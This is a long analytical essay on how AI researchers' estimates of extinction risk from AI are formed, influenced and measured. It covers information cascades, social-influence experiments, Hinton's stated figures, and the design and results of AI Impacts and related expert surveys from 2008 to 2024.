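For example, researchers might decide one after another whether to sign a letter calling AI an extinction risk. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the letter is as likely to be right as wrong. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three, sees the earlier decisions, and follows their own evidence when the evidence for and against is equal. If the first two sign, the third can infer that both had evidence in favour. Even if the third's own evidence is against, the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour, so the third signs too. The fourth learns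 nothing from that signature, because the third would have signed either way, so the fourth is in the same position and also signs regardless of their own evidence.

If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so one group in five eventually copies a mistake. A thousand signatures may then reflect only two people's evidence. The consensus would also be fragile, because published evidence as strong as two contrary private findings would bring the odds back to even, and the next person would again rely on their own judgement.

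A stated probability reveals more about the strength of a person's evidence than a signature does, because others can see whether it is 30% or 60%. Cascades therefore describe who signs letters, or who admits to being worried at all, better than they describe how people answer a survey.

### Experiments on groups that see one another's answers

Psychologists and network scientists have tested whether groups estimate facts better or worse when their members see one another's answers. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and tested them in twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's mean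 after each round, and on two they saw every individual estimate. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much more alike, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates. On average, a range around the middle had to include about one more person's estimate on each side to contain it. Even so, the students became more confident.

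Lorenz and colleagues measured error and diversity on a logarithmic scale, where a simple identity holds:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity of the answers.

Here the errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the answers. Listening to others reduced diversity but barely changed the group's error, so it must have made the students more accurate on average. All-things-considered estimates of p(doom) involve the same trade-off.

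Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about social influence. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition, and compared their answers before and after seeing other people's. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones, which fits Golub and Jackson's warning about dominant members. In a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

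The effect of centralization also depends on what people believed at the start, as Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants. In the Zurich data, for example, the true answer to the question about murders was 198. The mean of the first estimates was 838, because a few people guessed far too high, while the geometric mean was 174. Seeing the mean pulled students' later estimates upwards, which made them slightly more accurate because most had started too low. If most had started too high, the same pull would have made them less accurate.

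Answers to the extinction question are skewed in the same direction, with a mean well above the median. If researchers revised their estimates towards whichever average they had read about, publicising the mean would raise most of their estimates, which publicising the median would not do. A survey organisation or newspaper could then influence the next survey's results by choosing which average to emphasise. Lorenz and colleagues removed four of the Zurich students' estimates as jokes, some of which were apparently attempts to see how far one enormous answer would move the group's mean.

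Listening to other people doesn't always produce agreement. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 factual questions and could revise each answer after seeing another person's answer and how confident that person was. In a model based on these revisions, a group can converge or split into camps. The persistent gap between optimists and pessimists about AI therefore doesn't prove that they have failed to influence one another.

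When most of a group shares a bias, discussion concentrates the answers around the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to correct for this by using differences in how readily people give way to others. In DeGroot's model, stubborn people already have extra influence, which makes the group more accurate if they are stubborn because they know more. An experimenter can check this for calorie estimates by looking up the answer, but nobody can tell whether the people who refuse to change their p(doom) are the best informed.

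These experiments may understate how much people copy one another's estimates of extinction risk. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded leaders, arguments and group pressure, and they expected herding to be stronger on questions without a known correct answer.

### Hinton's two figures

Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his concerns about AI. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but gave 10 to 20% once he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

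These figures imply a weight on his own opinion, if one makes an assumption about his peers. Suppose that his independent impression is 50%, his peers' average is 5%, and he reports 15%, the middle of his range. If w is the weight he gives himself,

15 = 50w + 5(1 − w),

so w = 10/45, or about 0.22. A report of 10% would mean a weight of 0.11, and a report of 20% would mean 0.33. The result also depends on how he combines the opinions, since averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives 0.41 for the same three numbers. Hinton has not said what he thinks his peers' average is, and "more than 50%" could mean 70%, so none of these weights is a measurement. But he clearly doesn't count himself as one voice among 1,321, which would have left him at about 5.03%.

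Suppose a colleague whose independent impression is 5% hears Hinton's 15%, mistakes it for his independent impression, and moves halfway towards it, to 10%. The colleague means to give Hinton half the weight, but Hinton had already given 78% of the weight to his peers' opinion in reaching 15%. Hinton's own reasoning therefore gets a weight of only 0.11 in the colleague's new estimate, and the peers' opinion counts twice, once directly and once through Hinton. If the colleague had heard Hinton's independent impression of 50% and moved halfway towards that, the new estimate would have been 27.5%.

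The error can also run in the other direction. If all his peers raise their estimates to 10% and Hinton mistakes this for new evidence, he would now report 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 10%, or about 19%. His colleagues hear this and raise their estimates again. If everyone keeps returning to their original independent impression and applying the same weights, Hinton eventually reports 21% and his colleagues report 13%, although nobody has learned anything about AI since he first said 15%. A survey could detect this by asking each person for both their independent impression and their all-things-considered estimate, because the independent impressions would have stayed at 50% and 5% while the all-things-considered estimates rose.

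### Measuring one person's effect

Nobody has recorded how much weight AI researchers give to one another's opinions, so the influence of a real speaker has to be estimated from how answers change. The change in an aggregate between two dates has several parts:

observed change = the speaker's influence + common shocks + changes in who answers + chance.

Common shocks are hard to separate from influence because people tend to issue warnings after something alarming happens. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Hinton's warnings made the news in May. Some researchers may have become more worried because of GPT-4, some because of Hinton, and some only because they encountered both.

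That last group makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly. Suppose a new model alone would raise the mean p(doom) by 1 point, a famous warning alone would also raise it by 1 point, and the two together raise it by 5. Without the warning the rise would have been 1 point, so the warning's influence is 4 points. By the same reasoning, the model's influence is also 4 points. Each figure correctly measures how much smaller the rise would have been without that cause, but they can't be added together, because they sum to 8 points and the total rise was 5.

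The easiest way to look for influence is to ask people who changed their minds what persuaded them. An interviewer can find out whether someone accepted an argument or deferred to a reputation. For p(doom), the interviewer would need a random sample of researchers, including those whose estimates fell or stayed the same, and would have to ask what had influenced their estimates before mentioning any names. Even then, a researcher who was alarmed by GPT-4 in March and read about Hinton in May may credit Hinton, because a person's warning is easier to remember than a gradual change of mood. People may also be reluctant to admit that they deferred to a celebrity.

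Surveying the same people twice avoids relying on their memories and rules out a change of sample. The organisers would have to track individual respondents, repeat the wording exactly, and ideally ask for both kinds of estimate. Such a panel also reduces the effect of chance. If estimates varied as much as in 2023 and two separate samples of 1,321 people answered before and after a warning, the difference between their means would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the same 1,321 people answered twice, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. But a panel doesn't remove the effect of a shock common to all respondents. If GPT-4 raised everyone's estimate by three points, that increase would appear in every second answer, whether or not the respondent had heard of Hinton.

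In a before-and-after series, analysts measure the aggregate many times and check whether it changes abruptly when someone speaks. For p(doom), this would require at least weekly answers to one fixed question, starting well before the warning, to show whether estimates were already rising. Annual surveys are too infrequent to separate events that happen close together. GPT-4's release and Hinton's departure from Google, for example, both fell between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. A jump within two days of a speech would be better evidence, but it can still mislead if the warning sets off a wider story. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. A poll taken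 that week would have combined reactions to Coxon, to other researchers' figures and to the panic.

Analysts can use a comparison group to subtract the effect of events that influence everyone equally. Suppose that mean p(doom) rose from 10% to 16% among researchers who heard a warning, and from 8% to 12% among similar researchers who didn't. The estimated influence of the warning is the difference between the two changes, 6 − 4 = 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the warning. If the first group also used new AI systems more, and this raised its mean by two extra points, the warning had no effect. The method also understates the influence of a famous warning in a community as closely connected as AI research, because people who missed the warning soon hear about it from colleagues and change their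 estimates too.

Random assignment solves the problem of unlike groups. A survey could show a randomly chosen half of its respondents a summary of Hinton's argument just before the extinction question, and any earlier shock would affect both halves alike. The difference between the halves' answers would measure the effect of a few minutes' reading on people who may already know the argument. It would not include any later effect of respondents persuading others. In the example with A, B and C, hearing A once raises B's estimate by 22.5 points, but B's estimate eventually rises by 32.

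### What happens after a star scientist dies

A natural experiment is an accident that separates one cause from the others almost as well as random assignment would. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used as a natural experiment the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A death removes a leader at a time that usually has little to do with the state of the field, especially when it is sudden, as 185 of these deaths were.

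Azoulay and colleagues used the content of papers, rather than who cited or collaborated with whom, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of living stars, chosen to be of similar age and to have published comparable papers in the same journals and years. The two sets of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths. Because the deaths were spread over almost three decades, no single discovery or change in funding could explain the changes that followed them. The researchers also adjusted for calendar year and the age of the subfield.

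After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else, excluding the star's own papers, rose by 8.6%. The increase among outsiders was about 38% for papers in the most-cited 1%, and it came mainly from work that didn't cite the star. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge stars who were still alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them away by controlling grants or journals.

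The finding adds a kind of influence that DeGroot's model leaves out. A prominent person can affect a field's collective opinion by discouraging some people from joining it, without changing the mind of anyone already there. If researchers who disagreed with a leading pessimist or optimist avoided AI risk, a survey of the people who work on it would not include them. The study counted papers and grants, though, and does not show that anyone's beliefs changed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences whose researchers organise their work differently.

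A similar study of p(doom) would need dozens of prominent people to stop speaking publicly at unrelated times, and regular surveys of the communities around each of them. Only a handful of people in AI risk are as well known as Hinton. Their resignations can't stand in for sudden deaths, because people choose when to resign, often in response to the same events that alarm their colleagues. A study of a single departure also couldn't average out the effects of other events that month.

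A more practical test would be possible if a famous researcher spoke out unexpectedly during a survey. Analysts could compare people who answered in the days before with those who answered in the days after, provided that the two groups were otherwise alike and no new model or accident made news that week. If 1,321 answers were split evenly between the groups and varied as much as in 2023, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The speaker would have to shift the average answer by about 2.5 points within days for analysts to reliably distinguish the effect from chance.

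## The first surveys of researchers, 2008 to 2022

Computer scientists were giving opinions on an AI takeover long before anyone used the term p(doom). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Among those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. By 2008 researchers had begun to ask for probabilities.

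### Conference polls and invited experts, 2008 to 2013

In July 2008, participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, so participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median was 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction.

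Sandberg and Bostrom, who both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, and if some people left a blank to mean zero, the published medians are too high. They also didn't report how many people answered. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do.

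In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to answer a short questionnaire, and 170 did. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist one day and, on that assumption, to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

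| Group | Answered | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

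The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on who was in the sample. Two-thirds of the answers came from the conference groups, which were smaller than the Greek association but much more likely to respond. If each group had counted equally, the mean would have been 14%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors averaged about 7%.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking. The letter to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email to learn their views, but got only three more answers. They found no support in these answers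 for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI to arrive later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

### The "extremely bad" question in 2016, 2019 and 2022

The first AI Impacts survey went to mainstream machine learning researchers. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed a sample that didn't lean on "weird futurist conferences".

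Katja Grace and her colleagues kept the five outcomes but changed the example of an extremely bad one from existential catastrophe to human extinction. They also made the definition of HLMI stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 summary, mistakenly reported that 5% of 1,634 experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was the middle respondent's estimate, and nearly four-fifths of the 1,634 had not responded.

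In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put a similar question to people who had papers at the 2018 conferences, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (20%) responded. They also contacted everyone who had answered in 2016. Across the two groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run outcomes, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. But most of them had seen a new definition of HLMI, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

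AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to the 2016 definition and repeated most questions word for word. Between June and August, 738 of about 4,271 authors from the 2021 conferences responded (17%). The median was again 5%, but the mean had risen from 9% to 14%. If most respondents in each survey answered this question, and their answers varied as much as answers to the general extinction question did in 2023, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The median could easily have risen too. Of the 2022 respondents, 48% gave at least 10%, and two or three more in every hundred would have raised the median to 10%.

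Zhang and colleagues summarised respondents' outlook on HLMI in one number by scoring the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, which was not a statistically significant difference. The same calculation with AI Impacts' published means for 2022 gives 0.29. Researchers' outlook seems to have changed little between 2016 and 2019 and then become less optimistic, although the change of definition makes the 2019 figure less reliable. The 2022 survey closed in August, before the release of ChatGPT that November and the public warnings of 2023, so neither can explain the decline.

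Grace had meanwhile begun to doubt what respondents meant by "extremely bad". In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explains that she added two questions to check that people were not exaggerating merely disastrous outcomes. The general extinction question covers human extinction and an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. The other asks about the same outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answers were 5% and 10% respectively, although the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Different random groups answered the two questions, and Grace pointed out that the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

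Across these surveys, only the 2016 and 2022 versions of the "extremely bad" question support a direct comparison over time.

| Answers collected | Who answered | Event and conditions | Median | Mean | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants, number not reported | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction before 2100 | 5% | Not reported | None of the others |
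| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Existential catastrophe, if machines can do most professions | Not reported | 18% | None, though it looks like the 2016 question |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning authors in the whole survey | "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines can do every task | 5% | 9% | 2022, same question |
| 2019 | 373 machine learning authors | "Extremely bad" outcome, mostly with a weaker definition of HLMI | 2% | Not reported | None, though it looks like 2016 and 2022 |
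| 2022 | 738 machine learning authors in the whole survey | "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines can do every task | 5% | 14% | 2016, same question |
| 2022 | 149 of the 738 | General extinction question, no deadline or condition | 5% | Not reported | Later waves, but not the "extremely bad" question |
| 2022 | Another random group of the 738 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | Not reported | Later waves, but not the "extremely bad" question |

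### How AI Impacts runs its survey

Grace described the method in full in October 2025, in an FAQ that AI Impacts published to answer its critics. The team collects the names of everyone who has recently published at leading venues, finds as many email addresses as it can and writes to each person individually. Nobody can join through a link on social media, and the team doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023. In 2022 it first divided the authors at random between its own survey and one run by other researchers.

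AI Impacts doesn't mention risk in the survey invitation. In 2023, for example, it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". It announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays people who complete it, recently about $50 each. It also tests the questions beforehand by asking people to think aloud while answering, to find out how they understand the wording.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions, chosen at random, so the team can cover many topics in about 15 minutes. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, everyone was asked about "extremely bad" outcomes. Near the end, each person also got one of three extinction questions, the two from 2022 or a new version with a 100-year deadline, so each version got fewer answers. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question that year answered it, although some critics had concluded from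 the small numbers that most respondents skipped the extinction questions.

In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before, but its summary of the 2022 results doesn't report how their answers changed.

### Who doesn't answer, and who has barely thought about it

The usual criticism of these surveys is that at least four-fifths of the people invited don't respond, and that those who do may be unusually worried about AI. Grace replies that the response rate is ordinary. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, and for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people, about the size of the 2023 list, the expected rate was around 10%. But an ordinary response rate doesn't show that the people who answered are typical. Zhang and colleagues' respondents, for example, were cited less often than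 non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities.

In the 2022 survey, 17% of the people invited responded, and a quarter of those respondents gave a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome. For the median of everyone invited to be 0%, about 55% of the non-respondents would have had to answer 0%, more than twice the share among respondents. A smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents would bring the median down to 1% or 2%, and the response rate alone can't rule that out.

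AI Impacts has checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and called the differences small, though the respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average. In 2023, women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but their median extinction estimates were higher, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the result.

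Another worry is that people recognise the organisers and know what the survey is about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, FHI and MIRI, and each combination brought in 8–9% of recipients before reminders. She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. People can also look at the first three pages of questions before having to answer any. The third page is the first to mention extinction, and only about 15% of those who look at these pages then leave.

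Other critics object that many respondents have hardly considered the question. In the 2016 survey, a third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI might arrive. Grace uses the same kind of respondent to argue against selection bias, since people with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI frightened them. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

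This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5% median. But so many people answer exactly 5% that the two groups could have the same median and still hold different opinions. The evidence also doesn't make a guess by someone who has barely thought about AI risk any more reliable. Leaving those people out wouldn't make the results more reassuring, though, because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

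Grace defends the numbers as evidence of what researchers believe, not as reliable forecasts. They refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, even if the individual estimates are poor. She concedes that the results don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. She suggests measuring the remaining bias by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently.

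### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

People whose job is to study the long-term dangers of AI gave much higher figures. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

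Forty-four people (38%) replied. The median estimate was 20% (mean about 30%) for too little safety research and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems going against people's intentions. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. The event they were asked about is much broader than extinction, and one respondent complained that it could include a wonderful future that might have been better still, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 5% from machine learning researchers. The people Bensinger asked had also chosen to work on AI risk, many presumably because they already thought it was high.

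MIRI's staff had a large effect on the results. The five respondents who gave MIRI as their employer put the chance of AI systems going against people's intentions at 80% on average. By the leave-one-out measure, they raised the overall mean from about 35% to 40%.

A survey of a similar community had produced lower figures nine months earlier. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) received answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers invited. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse. Only one in 43 of the people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five in 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger also suspected the answer format, which offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, and so may have made low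 answers look more normal.

Bensinger's results were also higher than most estimates researchers had published under their own names. Several people discussing his survey online suggested that people give lower estimates in public. One participant in the 2020 survey had felt uneasy about answering 65% when he expected respected colleagues to answer 10%. He had also noticed that he unintentionally gave lower figures in conversations with people who might be put off by high ones. Bensinger thought that researchers sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worth worrying about, and like cranks when they call it likely. He added that if the first people to publish estimates happen to be optimists, other optimists may feel freer to speak and pessimists less free.

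Another commenter replied that the anonymous surveys of 2008, 2016 and 2020 had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone doesn't explain his results. His results may also reflect the number of MIRI staff among the respondents, the breadth of the question, or respondents' knowledge that Bensinger was a pessimist. But if some people do lower their figures in public, other researchers hear estimates lower than the speakers believe and take them into account in their own.

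### What Bostrom's book may have changed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's online essays helped make AI catastrophe a subject that researchers could discuss in detail. Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper, for instance, cites the book for the idea of human-level AI and for the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself. If the book also changed mainstream researchers' estimates, surveys from before and after its publication might differ.

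The best available comparison is between the 29 most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom in 2013 and the machine learning researchers who answered in 2016. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 8% before the book and 9% after it. On a scale from +2 to −2, the average outlook was 0.51 before and 0.52 after. The 2013 mean for all four groups was 18%, so comparing that figure with the 9% from 2016 could wrongly suggest that the book had greatly reduced researchers' concern.

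The book could have had some influence even though the figures of 8% and 9% are close. The two surveys sampled different people and defined HLMI differently. The 2013 mean comes from only 29 answers. If opinions varied as much as in 2023, its standard error would be about four points, so a real change of several points could have gone unnoticed. The published results also don't separate people who had read the book from people who hadn't.

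Other events in those years could have changed researchers' minds. In May 2014, shortly before the book appeared, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Deep learning then advanced quickly, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey. If these successes made researchers more hopeful while the book made them more worried, the average could have stayed the same even though the book influenced them.

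The larger rise, from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, is even harder to credit to the book, which was already two years old by 2016. Many of the 2022 respondents were probably new to the field, since AI Impacts contacted more than twice as many authors as in 2016. Both surveys presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a capable system with slightly wrong goals may sacrifice things people care about. The share of researchers who thought his argument described one of the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 21%. The surveys can't show whether Russell persuaded them or whether better AI systems made his argument more convincing.

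Yudkowsky's influence would probably be clearest at MIRI, which he founded. Its staff gave by far the highest estimates in Bensinger's survey, but people who already shared his fears were more likely to apply to work there.

Bostrom had a more visible effect on how researchers' opinions were measured. He helped run the 2008 and 2012–13 surveys, and the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys reused, with small changes, the five outcomes that he and Müller used in 2012. Grace and colleagues based their definition of HLMI on his and Müller's and thanked him for inspiring their work, which FHI, where he worked, helped fund. AI Impacts then worded the general extinction question and chose to count severe disempowerment along with extinction. Without this small group, there might have been no regular figure to report, or the figure might have been for a different event.

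None of these choices changed what researchers believed at the time, but the published results may have done so later. According to Grace, the 2017 paper on the first AI Impacts survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year. By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine press articles from that year that cited its 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. Researchers who read one of these articles before answering the 2023 survey may have repeated a number that AI Impacts itself had published.

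## Public warnings and survey results, 2023 and 2024

Between AI Impacts' 2022 survey and its next one, in October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In the same period, several of the most famous scientists in the field warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. The surveys of 2023 and 2024 are therefore a good place to check whether such warnings can change researchers' estimates.

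### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. No leading laboratory paused. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but they didn't say in the letter how likely that was.

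Geoffrey Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. On 1 May he announced that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, but no longer did. He explained why in other interviews that week. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know much more than any one person, so he suspected they had a better way of learning. Copies of the same model can also learn different things and share them almost instantly, which people can't do.

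Bengio gave a similar reason for changing his position. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that he and his colleagues had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now "it might be just in a few years". He also wrote that summer about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work could do great harm.

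On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories. People with very different estimates could sign the statement, so other researchers couldn't tell from the signatures how large the signatories thought the risk was.

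Hinton and Bengio explained why they changed their minds, but their accounts don't show whether they influenced other researchers. The next survey came only five months after the statement.

### Researchers' answers in October 2023

In the 2023 wave, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted. Almost all the questions were identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table compares the answers to the three questions about catastrophe that AI Impacts asked in both years.

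| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The version of the extinction question with a 100-year deadline was new in 2023, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. None of the medians in the table changed. The mean rose by half a point on the general extinction question and fell by about a point on the question about losing control. The 2022 figures are imprecise because so few people answered each question. For the general question, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a real rise of three points could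 easily have gone unnoticed. The two extinction questions combined show a fall of about 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which makes a true rise of more than about three points unlikely.

The fall on the "extremely bad" question, from 14% to 9%, is too large to be due to chance. The share of people who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. This catastrophe question had the most answers in both years, and estimates fell when the warnings would be expected to raise them. But Grace and colleagues found that the average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, as people moved probability from both ends of the scale towards the middle.

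The format of the questions is another reason to be careful with that fall. In 2023 the mean was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes and 16.2% on the general extinction question. People answering the five-outcome question had to assume that machines would be able to do every task, which should if anything have made catastrophe look more likely. The change of format therefore seems to have made a difference of about seven points, far more than the year's events made to the answers on extinction.

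Researchers did change their minds about when powerful AI would arrive. In 2022 their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060 (AI Impacts first published 2059, then slightly corrected the calculation). In 2023, little more than a year later, the date was 2047, thirteen years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for machines taking over every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Katja Grace thought the most obvious cause was ChatGPT and the attention it received, though she was surprised that researchers had reacted so strongly.

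Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys asked about 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average date moved by one year.

So the researchers in the survey had accepted the premise that alarmed Hinton and Bengio, but had not raised their estimates of extinction. These answers can be consistent, because the general extinction question has no deadline. A person who was already sure that such machines would arrive eventually could expect them thirteen years earlier and still answer 5%, unless the earlier date made the machines more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for safety research.

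Answers to the other questions about risk don't suggest that the warnings had won many researchers over by October 2023 either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 55% of respondents in 2023 thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022. Two of the field's most-cited scientists had just expressed such concerns, and they could hardly have misunderstood the research. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 68% to 70%. The share who thought Russell's argument about systems with slightly wrong goals pointed to one of the field's most important problems fell from 21% to 13%.

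### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results came out during a public panic about AI, which can't have affected answers given 21 months earlier.

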